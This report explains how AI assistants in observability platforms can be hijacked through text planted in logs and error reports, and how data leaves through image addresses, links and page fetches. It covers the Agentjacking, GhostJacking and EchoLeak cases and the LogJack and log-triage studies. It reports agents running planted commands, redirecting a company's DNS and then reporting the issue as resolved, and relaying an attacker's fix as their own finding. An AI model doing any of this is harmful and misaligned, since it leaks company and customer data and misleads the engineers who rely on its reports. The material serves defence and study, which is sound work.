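# Risks of AI assistants that can read company telemetry and follow external links

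## What telemetry assistants read and what they can contact

Telemetry is the data that computer systems record about themselves as they run, such as which requests arrived, how long each one took and what failed. Companies gather it in observability platforms such as Grafana, Datadog and Sentry, where staff search and chart it when something breaks. Several of these platforms now include an assistant, which is a language model that can use company data and tools to answer staff questions or act for them. Engineers can type a question in English instead of writing a query in a specialised language, and get back an explanation and a chart.

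Customers, passing visitors and automated scanners send the requests that a company's systems log, so those logs contain text that outsiders chose. An attacker can plant instructions in that text. If the assistant follows them, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, because the instructions came from material the model read rather than from its user. The main worry is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of private data to someone outside the company. A planted record could also mislead the diagnosis, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) includes compromised operational evidence in its threat model alongside attacks carried by prompts.

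Most of the assistants that researchers have evaluated cannot change the systems they monitor. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 of them by what each did when tested. Fourteen only retrieved information and gave advice, six chose their own queries but could not alter anything, and two had the authority to make changes. The lack of write access makes an accidental outage less likely, but it protects much less against leaks, which require only the ability to read data and a way to send it out.

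### Logs, metrics, traces and error reports

The samples below come from an invented online shop whose checkout is failing.

```
LOG
2026-10-06T11:02:14Z level=ERROR service=checkout userId=48213
  error="payment timed out" userAgent="Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0) ..."

METRIC
checkout_errors_total{region="eu", reason="timeout"}  412

TRACE
trace=7f3a span=1 parent=none  "submit order"       2140 ms
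trace=7f3a span=2 parent=1     "charge card"        2065 ms
trace=7f3a span=3 parent=2     "look up customer"   1990 ms

ERROR REPORT
TimeoutError: no answer from customer database
  in chargeCard, checkout.js line 88
  browser=Chrome  page=/basket  user=48213  attachment=settings.txt
```

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting telemetry, defines a log in *Logs* as a timestamped text record of an event. A metric is a number recorded over time, with labels attached. A trace follows one request through several services. Each line is a step, called a span, and OpenTelemetry links the steps by a shared trace ID and a parent ID. Here the trace shows that the customer lookup took 1,990 of the 2,140 milliseconds, which the metric alone does not show. An error report describes a crash and may include attached files. Sentry's *Key Terms & Features* gives configuration files and log files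 as examples.

These records differ in how much an outsider can write into them. A metric is mostly numbers, but the log line contains a User-Agent string. Browsers use this string to describe themselves, but anyone who writes their own request can put other words there. The string is therefore an attacker-writable field, which is a part of a log or error report whose content an outsider can choose.

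Error reports can be even more open. A web page that reports its own crashes must contain the address it sends the reports to, so any visitor can find that address. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* describes these addresses as safe to publish because they only let people send new events, not read old ones. Sentry also acknowledges that any user can send events containing whatever they want, but calls such abuse rare and offers controls to block senders or replace the address. Fake reports are mostly a nuisance when only people read them, but the ability to send them matters much more when a model with access to other company data reads them too.

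### How private data ends up there

Error logs often end up containing personal data because diagnosing problems requires detail. OpenTelemetry's own example of a well-structured login record includes a username, an IP address, a browser description and a copy of the server's response. The example masks the password with asterisks but leaves the login token, which has its own field in the response, unmasked. A login token proves that a user has already signed in, so anyone who holds a valid one may be able to act as that user without knowing the password.

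Credentials often reach logs when a developer records whole requests and responses while debugging, including any secrets they contain. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* warns that telemetry always carries a risk of inadvertently capturing personal information, and that the project's collection tools cannot determine on their own what is sensitive in a given company. It leaves that responsibility with the company, even for records emitted by code libraries the company installed but did not write.

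Companies connect business data more deliberately. Grafana Labs, in *Stop switching tools to find answers* (2026), announced in July that Grafana Assistant could query more than 30 kinds of data source. Many of these hold more than telemetry, including the data warehouse Snowflake, the databases Oracle and MongoDB, and Jira, where teams keep their work tickets. Grafana Labs suggests asking the assistant for cost trends from Snowflake next to the infrastructure metrics behind them. This is useful, but a company that connects its order database to chart sales per minute may also have given the assistant access to the orders themselves.

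An assistant's data scope is the set of records it can read during a task. Grafana Labs explains in *Your data and security* that the permissions of the person asking determine this scope in Grafana. The assistant can therefore read any record that employee can.

### One question, step by step

Grafana Labs documents its assistant in enough detail to trace what happens when an engineer at the shop asks, "Why are checkout requests failing?"

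1. The engineer types the question in a browser. The request goes to Grafana Cloud, the company's hosted service, which adds some conversation context and forwards everything to a Claude model through Anthropic, Google or Amazon, as Grafana Labs sets out in *Your data and privacy*. A customer that runs Grafana on its own servers still sends assistant requests through a paired Grafana Cloud backend.

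2. The assistant decides where to look. It picks data sources from the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and any stored notes, though the engineer can name a source explicitly. Grafana Labs, in *Control Assistant data sources*, describes the queries as passing through the same proxy that serves ordinary dashboards, so the same access checks apply.

3. The results come back and go into the model's context, the text it works from when it produces its next output. **Outside text enters here.** The log lines arrive with whatever User-Agent strings and error messages outsiders supplied, and they sit in the same context as the engineer's question. groundcover, another observability vendor, describes in *Privacy and security* a similar sequence, in which its agent service queries logs, traces and metrics and passes on the relevant results.

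4. The assistant may go round again. In Grafana Labs' worked example of a failing checkout service, it finds a jump in errors in one monitoring product, slow queries in a MongoDB database and a recent schema change in a Jira ticket, all in one conversation. Each round adds to the context, so a line from a public log can end up beside rows from a private database. **A request can leave at this step** if the assistant searches the web, fetches a page or calls an outside tool.

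5. The answer travels back through Grafana Cloud and the browser displays it. **A request can leave here too.** Assistants commonly write in Markdown, a notation in which a few plain characters mark headings, links and images, and the display software renders it as a formatted page. To render an image, the browser normally has to request it from the address given, and it does so without a click. A link waits for somebody to click it.

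Egress is any way for information to leave the company's systems, including a request for an image or a web page. It is often legitimate. For example, the model provider in step 1 receives company data by design, under contract, and Grafana Labs states that its providers keep none of it. Exfiltration is egress to someone who should not have the data.

Grafana Labs also promises that requests never go directly from the user's browser to third parties. In context, that promise concerns traffic to AI providers and other connected services. An image address in a displayed answer is a separate issue, because the browser requests the image itself unless the display code stops it. SecurityWeek quotes Grafana Labs as saying it patched an issue in its Markdown image renderer after a report on an attack called GrafanaGhost, although the company disputes how easily anyone could have used it.

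Grafana also runs background agents that scan a customer's metrics, logs and traces and store descriptions of each service for later use, according to Grafana Labs' *Faster fixes, less context sharing*. Text that an outsider wrote into a log could therefore reach a model before any employee asks the assistant a question.

### Web search and outside tools

What an assistant can contact changes faster than what it can read, so the version of the documentation matters. As late as July 2026, Grafana Labs said its assistant reached the web through the search company Tavily and mentioned no restriction on which sites it could search. The current documentation names Amazon's and Anthropic's search services instead and limits the assistant's queries and results to an allowlist of three domains: Grafana's own and those of the open-source projects Prometheus and OpenTelemetry.

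Grafana makes an exception for agents it calls Grots, each of which works for a particular person. A Grot can search the open web once that person agrees, either for a single search or permanently. Open search mainly makes it easier for an attacker's text to reach the agent, since results can come from any public site. It is less useful for sending data to an attacker than fetching a page from an address the attacker controls, because the search terms go to the search provider, not to whoever runs the site.

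Assistants can contact more outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them to tools and data sources. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. Grafana Labs' *MCP servers* lists dozens of ready-made connections, including GitHub, Notion, Snowflake and Datadog, and customers can add others by entering an address. When the assistant calls a server, it sends the query, relevant context and, where configured, authentication details. Grafana Labs says that it cannot control what an outside server does with this material and that the customer bears the risk.

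Grafana labels each MCP tool "Read" or "Write", and an administrator can let the assistant run all the read-only tools without asking. The label describes what the tool does to the connected service. Even a read-only search sends the service text from the assistant, so a tool that changes nothing may still be a way to send data out.

Several of these controls are policy gates, which are checks that ordinary software outside the model uses to allow, block or hold a read or an outbound request. Examples are the permission check on a data source, Grafana's check that web addresses returned by Amazon's search service belong to an approved domain, and the approval prompt that holds an MCP call until a person decides. An instruction in the assistant's prompt to ignore suspicious logs is not a policy gate, because the model itself has to carry it out.

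### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the best-known account of when such an attack can steal data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he named three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He explained that language models follow instructions in text, but they receive all text as one sequence and cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. A developer can tell the model to ignore instructions in retrieved material, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, but the model does not behave identically every time and an attacker can rephrase without limit.

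Ordinary product features give a telemetry assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The private data comes from connections to databases and logs. The untrusted content comes from logged outside requests, error reports that anyone may submit, and web search. The assistant can communicate externally through rendered images, links, page fetching and MCP calls. A single product can also provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues filed by strangers, access private code repositories, and publish what it found there in a proposed code change.

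He also observes that vendors usually fixed the reported cases by blocking the route by which data could leave. That fix suits telemetry assistants, because one that could not read text from outsiders would be of little help in explaining why outsiders' requests fail, and one with no private data could answer few of the questions staff ask.

Willison's trifecta is a yes-or-no test, so it cannot rank the assistants that meet it. If a harmless dashboard counts as private, an assistant that can read only that dashboard can get the same result as one that can read the whole customer database. Blast radius can rank them, because it is the most harm one successful injection can do, given what the assistant can read, contact and change. Including what the assistant can change covers damage outside Willison's three conditions, such as a deleted ticket or an altered dashboard.

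### The online shop

The invented shop's assistant can query 20 data sources. Three hold customer records, two others contain stray credentials, and the remaining 15 contain neither. One of those 15 is the public error log, which anyone can write to. The assistant renders Markdown, including images, and can fetch web pages. Initially, no policy gate restricts which sources it reads for a given question or which addresses it contacts.

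To answer the engineer's question about checkout, the assistant needs perhaps four sources: the error log, the checkout metrics, the traces and the customer database where the delay occurs. It can still read the other 16 while it answers.

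## How an attacker's text in a log becomes an instruction

An attacker can get text to the shop's assistant by sending the shop a request that it will log. This does not require an account, a password or access to the logging system.

### From an outside request to the model's context

Developers usually log an error together with the input that caused it, because they need that input to reproduce the fault. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, a set of tests for assistants that debug cloud systems, points out that any user whose input triggers an error can therefore place text in the error log. At the online shop, the sequence would run like this:

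1. The attacker sends the checkout page a malformed request. One field, such as the User-Agent string, holds a few sentences written for a language model.
2. The checkout service cannot process the request and raises an error. Its logging code writes a line with the time, the service name, the error and the contents of that field.
3. The line sits in the public error log. The attacker does not have to do anything else.
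4. An engineer asks why checkout requests are failing. The assistant searches for recent checkout errors and finds the planted line, which really is a record of a recent checkout error.
5. The observability platform returns the matching lines, and the assistant's software copies them into the model's context next to the engineer's question.

An attacker who hides instructions in a web page depends on the victim's assistant opening that page. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a study of assistants for security teams, observe that delivery through logs takes the attacker no effort, because companies record incoming traffic by design. A single request can carry both a break-in attempt and the text meant to hide it from the assistant.

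Even when a firewall blocks an attacker's request, the log of the block can carry the attacker's text to any assistant that reviews it. Cloudflare, whose service sits between websites and their visitors, offers a firewall that rejects suspicious requests before they reach a site. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the security startup Tenet found that Cloudflare's recommended configuration logs a blocked request word for word.

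Attackers can also skip the website and submit a false record directly, which lets them control most of the record, including the error message, rather than one field. They can do this through Sentry's public reporting addresses or with Datadog's client tokens. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog tokens exposed in web pages and their response headers.

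Pandey and Bhujang treat six fields in a security log as writable by an attacker: the browser description, the requested web address, the body of the request, the name in a DNS lookup (the query that turns a site's name into a network address), the username in a login attempt and the raw message. For example, security staff want to know which accounts someone tried to enter, so the log of a failed login keeps whatever that person typed as a username, even if it is a paragraph of English.

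Outside text can also reach internal logs. According to Shah, it can come from the output of a malicious software package, a crafted response from another company's service or a contribution to a software build. Even if only a company's own programs write to a log, the company therefore cannot assume that the log is free of an attacker's text.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell evidence from commands

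Security engineers have dealt with a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, for almost 30 years. Programs query many databases in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into it. A visitor who types SQL can then change what the query does. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database uses that input only as a value, even if it contains SQL.

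David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent fix. Like Willison, David C starts from the point that a model receives all its text as one sequence. The model predicts each next token, a small piece of text, from that whole sequence, and nothing in it corresponds to the blank in a database query.

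Developers can mark log lines as data, and model providers can train models to prioritize the developer's instructions. David C describes these measures as imposing a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not contain one.

The post instead compares a language model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to plan as though an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. The post suggests that if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model. David C bases this argument on how the models work, and says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever find a fix.

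Telemetry poses a particular difficulty because genuine logs contain a lot of advice. An error message may name the setting to change, and an incident report may list the commands that fixed the same problem last time. A good assistant should use this information, so a developer cannot simply tell it to ignore every recommendation it finds in a log.

Shah's more effective attacks exploited this by imitating a company's repair instructions, with invented document numbers. Devstral 2, a model from the French company Mistral, ran one planted command in all five trials, justifying it by saying the resolution was "documented in the logs". A model that treats log text as instructions is dangerous even without an attacker. Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, issued dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials on records that contained no attack.

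### How often models ran planted commands

LogJack contains 42 records, which Shah stored as real resources in Amazon's cloud. They include application logs, error reports, build output and audit events. Thirty-two contain attacks meant to make the assistant widen an account's permissions, send data out, change settings, create resources or run code from elsewhere. The other ten are controls, with ordinary errors or reports of resolved incidents.

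Shah gave each of eight models three tools for reading records and two for running commands. Each model faced every attack five times under each of three sets of instructions, for 160 trials per set. The "active" instructions said the assistant could investigate and fix problems. The "passive" instructions added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes, and the "encouraged" instructions told it to execute fixes directly.

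The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The influence rate is the share in which the model issued any dangerous command. Suppose the command planted in the log gives an account administrator rights. A trial in which the model issues exactly that command counts towards both rates, while a trial in which it loosens a firewall rule instead counts only towards the influence rate.

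| Model | Hijack rate, active | Influence rate, active | Dangerous commands on harmless records, active | Hijack rate, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
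| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The influence rate is hard to interpret without comparing it with the results on harmless records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 harmless ones, so the planted text probably did affect it. Claude Opus 4.6 had an influence rate of 15.6%, compared with 18% on harmless records, which suggests that many of these commands had little to do with the attack. However, Opus did copy the attacker's command exactly in about 14 trials. The comparison is rough because the harmless records differed from the attacks in more than the planted text.

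A single instruction not to execute fixes cut the attack's success rate to near zero for every model except Llama. The instruction is easy to add, and a company that only wants a diagnosis has no reason to leave it out. But it worked by stopping the models from running commands, and a telemetry assistant can leak data without running any, for example by writing an image address into its answer.

LogJack measured what the models tried to do, not whether any data would have left the system, because Shah's software intercepted every command before it ran and ended the conversation at the first dangerous one. Shah also wrote all the attacks by hand, sorted commands with unvalidated pattern-matching rules, and did not test any commercial debugging product. The exact percentages may not apply to a particular assistant, but the differences between models are too large to be due to chance.

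An assistant can notice an attack and still carry out part of it. Sonnet 4.6 flagged an injection in 115 of its 160 active trials and Opus 4.6 in 128, but both still issued dangerous commands in some trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro once called a planted command suspicious, removed the web address the command would have sent data to, and then ran the rest, which changed a setting on what the test presented as a live system. A warning in an assistant's answer is therefore weak evidence that the assistant did nothing harmful.

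### Misleading the diagnosis

Some attackers want the assistant to describe a break-in as routine traffic, so that the security team is less likely to investigate. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, without any tools. They asked it to label a log entry as benign or malicious, summarise it, and recommend a response.

The pair generated 200 synthetic log entries for each test, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing or SQL injection. They added planted text to one attacker-writable field of every malicious entry and compared four approaches:

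- a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim that an administrator had already approved the entry
- fake formatting that imitated the end of the log and a verdict on it
- text that looked like encoded data

Four approaches, three jobs and four levels of defence make 48 conditions.

The blunt order never made the model label a malicious entry as benign. The false claim of authority did so for 68% of malicious entries when the model had no defences. When the model wrote summaries without defences, the fake formatting succeeded 96% of the time. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as a success for the attacker if it followed the planted instruction, left out the attack or reached a benign conclusion that the entry contradicted.

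Very few of those summaries contained an explicit "benign" label. Most omitted the attack or described it mildly, so a monitoring tool that looked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of them. A model can go wrong in more ways when it writes a summary than when it assigns a label, because it has to choose which facts to include and how strongly to state them. A telemetry assistant's main job is to explain problems in prose.

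These results come from one old model and synthetic logs, so the 96% may not hold for a current product. The study also measured misleading answers, not data theft. An attacker could combine the two, however, by instructing the assistant to send data out and give the engineer an unremarkable answer.

### Attacks through Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog

The most realistic demonstrations come from Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection against hijacked assistants. It benefits if the problem looks serious, and the success rates below are its own figures. It targeted coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, which can run commands on a developer's computer, unlike most of the telemetry assistants Zhao and colleagues audited.

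Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that Tenet calls Agentjacking. The attacker takes a Sentry reporting address from a website's code and uses it to submit a false error report. The report contains a section that looks like Sentry's advice on resolving the error. When a developer asks the assistant to fix outstanding Sentry errors, the assistant retrieves the report through MCP and follows the advice, which installs and runs the attacker's software. That software runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read the cloud keys and access tokens on the machine and send them out.

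Tenet claims an 85% success rate in controlled tests, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, and says the assistants ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also says that more than 100 assistants acted on its planted errors. Its most quoted figure is 2,388 exposed organisations, which Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes as organisations whose Sentry reporting addresses Tenet could find. Sentry designed these addresses to be public, so an attacker could send false reports to these organisations, but the figure doesn't measure how many have an assistant that would act on one.

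Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web, Sentry agreed that the problem exists but declined to make a fundamental change, saying the attack is "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one specific piece of attack text, which does little because an attacker can write different text. If Sentry was reported correctly, its point is reasonable, because its service must accept error reports from software on strangers' computers and cannot tell a real crash from a well-made imitation.

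At the DEF CON security conference later in 2026, Tenet presented a broader version that it calls Ghostjacking. The Cloudflare attack begins with the blocked request described earlier. When an engineer asks the assistant to review the firewall's findings, it reads the planted text, which describes a supposed fault in the company's DNS settings. Those settings determine where the company's web and email traffic goes. In Tenet's demonstration, Cursor had one MCP connection for reading Cloudflare's data and another for changing its settings. It responded to the supposed fault by pointing the company's traffic at the attacker, and according to SecurityWeek, it then reported the issue as resolved.

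In the Datadog attack, a fake diagnostic alert led Claude Code to run a command and send out cloud credentials. SC Media reports that Tenet also found at least 48 organisations, six of them in the Fortune 500, with a Cloudflare connection that might be vulnerable to the first attack.

Tenet says that the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. The same model never copied a planted command in LogJack, where the statistical margin on its 0% rate reached only 2.3%. The gap is too wide to be chance, but differences between the tests might explain it. Shah's hijack rate counts only exact copies, while Tenet counted a successful takeover by any command. The assistants also ran in different software and had different tools. Shah wrote 32 attacks in advance and used them on every model, whereas Tenet has described refining an attack against its target.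 Neither SecurityWeek nor SC Media gives the number of trials behind Tenet's figure, so it is hard to judge how reliable the figure is. Even so, a model's 0% rate on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence that it will resist a new one.

In the Sentry version of Ghostjacking, the planted text passed through two assistants. Seer, Sentry's assistant, read the false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. When Cursor queried Sentry about the error, it received Seer's analysis, with nothing in the text to show that an outsider had written the fix, and acted on it.

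An assistant can also lose track of where text came from when it stores notes for later. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of how assistants move information between steps, cites tests in which systems condensed their stored notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the system kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on using it. The review also cites a web assistant that read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions and recalled them on other sites. Grafana's background agents store descriptions of a company's services, as the previous section explained. Nobody has shown this attack against them, but a company that deletes a poisoned log line should probably also check what its assistant wrote down after reading it.

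### Filters and warnings

Companies can buy an input filter, a separate program that scans text for injected instructions before the model reads it. Shah ran LogJack's attacks through several of them. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of 32, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also caught one, but it raised a false alarm on a harmless record. Amazon's Bedrock filter did not inspect tool results, so it did not scan log lines that arrived through a tool.

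The filters did detect the same attacks when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log entry. Shah suggests that the makers trained the filters on openly hostile phrases, and that timestamps, service names and error codes make an attack look like normal operational data. A company that tests a filter by pasting in a well-known attack could therefore get a good result even if the filter does little to protect its logs. Shah reported the Model Armor failure to Google, which replied that its reward programme for security reports does not cover bypasses of safety filters.

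A keyword list cannot block every attack because, as David C notes, there are endless ways to rephrase one. These lists most often target orders to ignore previous instructions, but in Pandey and Bhujang's labelling tests, such an order did not work even without a filter.

Their study also compared defences that developers can build themselves. The first wrapped each log field in tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The second added a scrubber that replaced suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags, dropped the scrubber, and restricted the model's output to a few fixed answers. The middle column below averages the results of all four attack approaches across the three jobs. The right-hand column averages only the results of the most successful approach to each job.

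| Defence | Average success, all approaches | Average success, best approach per job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% |
| Tags and a warning | 17.3% | 43% |
| Tags, warning and scrubber | 13.2% | 26% |
| Tags, warning and fixed answers | 11.8% | 30% |

Pandey and Bhujang call the fixed answers their strongest defence because they cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes the encoded-looking text, which failed in every condition, and the blunt order, which nearly always failed. A real attacker would drop both. An attacker who picked the best approach for each job would still succeed about 30% of the time against the fixed answers and slightly less often against the scrubber, though that difference is small enough to be noise.

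Adding a defence also made one attack more successful. The false claim of authority succeeded on 15% of labelling attempts when the defences were tags and a warning, but on 33% when the researchers also restricted the answers the model could give. They suggest that the false claim tips the model towards "benign" when it has few options, but they did not test that explanation.

### How well current models resist

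The models in these experiments are no longer the newest, and resistance to prompt injection has improved considerably. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On a benchmark of indirect prompt injections, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%.

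The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the benchmark to the security firm Gray Swan. It also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software. A company that connects the same model to its logs through different software should not assume the same result.

Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker of its own, which covers newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

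Nemotron is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Gray Swan found that such models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A company with sensitive telemetry can keep its logs away from an outside AI provider by running an open-weight model in-house, but the assistant may then be much more likely to follow instructions that an attacker has written into those logs.

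None of these scores directly measures how a model handles telemetry, and results can differ sharply between settings. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in resistance came in coding, control of a computer's screen and web browsing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, in a restricted coding environment, withstood all 200 attempts without extra safeguards. When the same model controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

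Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned at the tracker's launch that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. These passages are harder to spot in an error log than in an email or on a shopping page, because they look much like the rest of the log.

### Attackers who adapt

Success rates for a single attempt understate the risk when an attacker can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an earlier Claude model on a Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

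If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, especially for a hundred attempts, which suggests that attacks failed in some scenarios however often the attacker tried and succeeded fairly quickly in others. Repetition helps an attacker a great deal but does not guarantee success.

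Attackers can also adapt to a defence. Shah cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which attacks tailored to each defence got past all eight defences tested. Model developers now run such tests themselves. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, and on 2.09% with safeguards. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded on the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Safeguards lowered the success rate in both tests but did not bring it to zero.

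Attackers also tend to succeed more often over a conversation than with a single message. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models in which attackers typed to the model directly and could rephrase after a refusal. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% with a single message to 24.7% over a conversation for GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three of Amazon's models were instead more vulnerable to single messages.

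An attacker who plants text in a log cannot converse with the company's assistant. They do not see its answer and may not know whether it ever read the text. But anyone can buy access to most of the leading models, so the attacker can build a rough copy of a telemetry assistant and practise on it before sending anything to the real target.

Tenet tried something similar in a laboratory test, setting one AI session to attack another. The attacking session kept adjusting its text until the target carried out the attack. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet as saying that each refusal revealed the wording the target would accept.

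Planting the finished text also takes little effort. An attacker can send the shop thousands of requests, each worded slightly differently, and one troubleshooting question may pull several of them into the model's context. If the attacker uses the text to tell the assistant to contact their own server, they can also learn which wording worked when a request arrives there.

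## How data leaves through images, links and page requests

Every request for a web page or an image includes the address requested, so it sends some text to whoever runs the server. An attacker can steal data by getting an assistant to write it into an address on the attacker's server. The data leaves when a browser or another program requests that address.

### What an address can carry

A visitor who searches the online shop for red shoes might request this address:

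```
shop.example/search?q=red+shoes
```

The part of a web address before the first single slash identifies the server. The server receives everything after it, which can include search words, but also a username, a password or a row from a database. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), websites commonly log the addresses that people request, so a server's owner can read them later.

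In a typical attack, the attacker plants an instruction that contains the beginning of a web address and directs the model to complete it with private data. The data arrives with the request, so the attacker's server does not have to return a real page or picture. Encrypting the connection hides the address from eavesdroppers but not from the attacker, who runs the server that decrypts it.

An attacker could plant an instruction in the shop's error log for the assistant to include a small image in its answer, with a customer's details at the end of the image's address. The engineer would see an explanation of the checkout failure and perhaps a broken image icon.

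The routes out differ in what makes the request, what the user has to do, and whether the reply goes back to the model:

| Route | What makes the request | What the user must do after asking a question | Does the model read the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | The user's browser | Click the link | No |
| Image | The user's browser | Nothing | No |
| Link preview | The chat program, often from its maker's servers | Nothing | Usually not |
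| Page fetch | The assistant's server | Nothing | Yes |

### Links that somebody has to click

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a case from August 2024 in which data could leave only if the user clicked a link. Slack is a workplace chat program, and Slack AI answers questions using a company's messages. It searched the private channels open to the person asking and every public channel, including ones that person had never joined.

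In the demonstration, an employee had stored an API key, a password that one program uses to access another, in a private channel. The attacker, who needed an account in the same Slack workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the employee asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages and followed the attacker's instruction by displaying an error message with a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker. Slack AI cited only the employee's private channel as its source, so an investigator would have had little reason to look at the attacker's channel.

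Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behaviour. Willison (2024) took this reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. Slack was right that any employee could read public channels, but the attack used a public message to extract a private one. Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* reports that Slack then released a patch. Slack said the flaw worked only in very limited circumstances and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

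Having to click a link gives users only a little protection. A link can display any text, regardless of its address, and an engineer who asks about a failing checkout expects to see links to dashboards and repair instructions.

### Images that load without a click

An attacker who uses an image does not need the user to click anything. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he recalls that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing ChatGPT at the time. Microsoft changed its Bing Chat assistant in May 2023. GrafanaGhost, the reported attack on Grafana's assistant, also relied on an image request.

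Microsoft's fix used a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser. The policy can include an allowlist of servers that a page may load images from, and the browser blocks images from any other server. This works well if none of the listed servers will forward a request to the attacker.

### EchoLeak

Researchers got past such a policy in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's email, files and chats. They called the attack EchoLeak, and public registers of software flaws list it as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the account of the team that found it, at the security company Aim Security. The attack went like this:

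1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. The instructions read as though they are for the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets the email through.

2. The email sits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. Copilot looks for material relevant to each question, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section.

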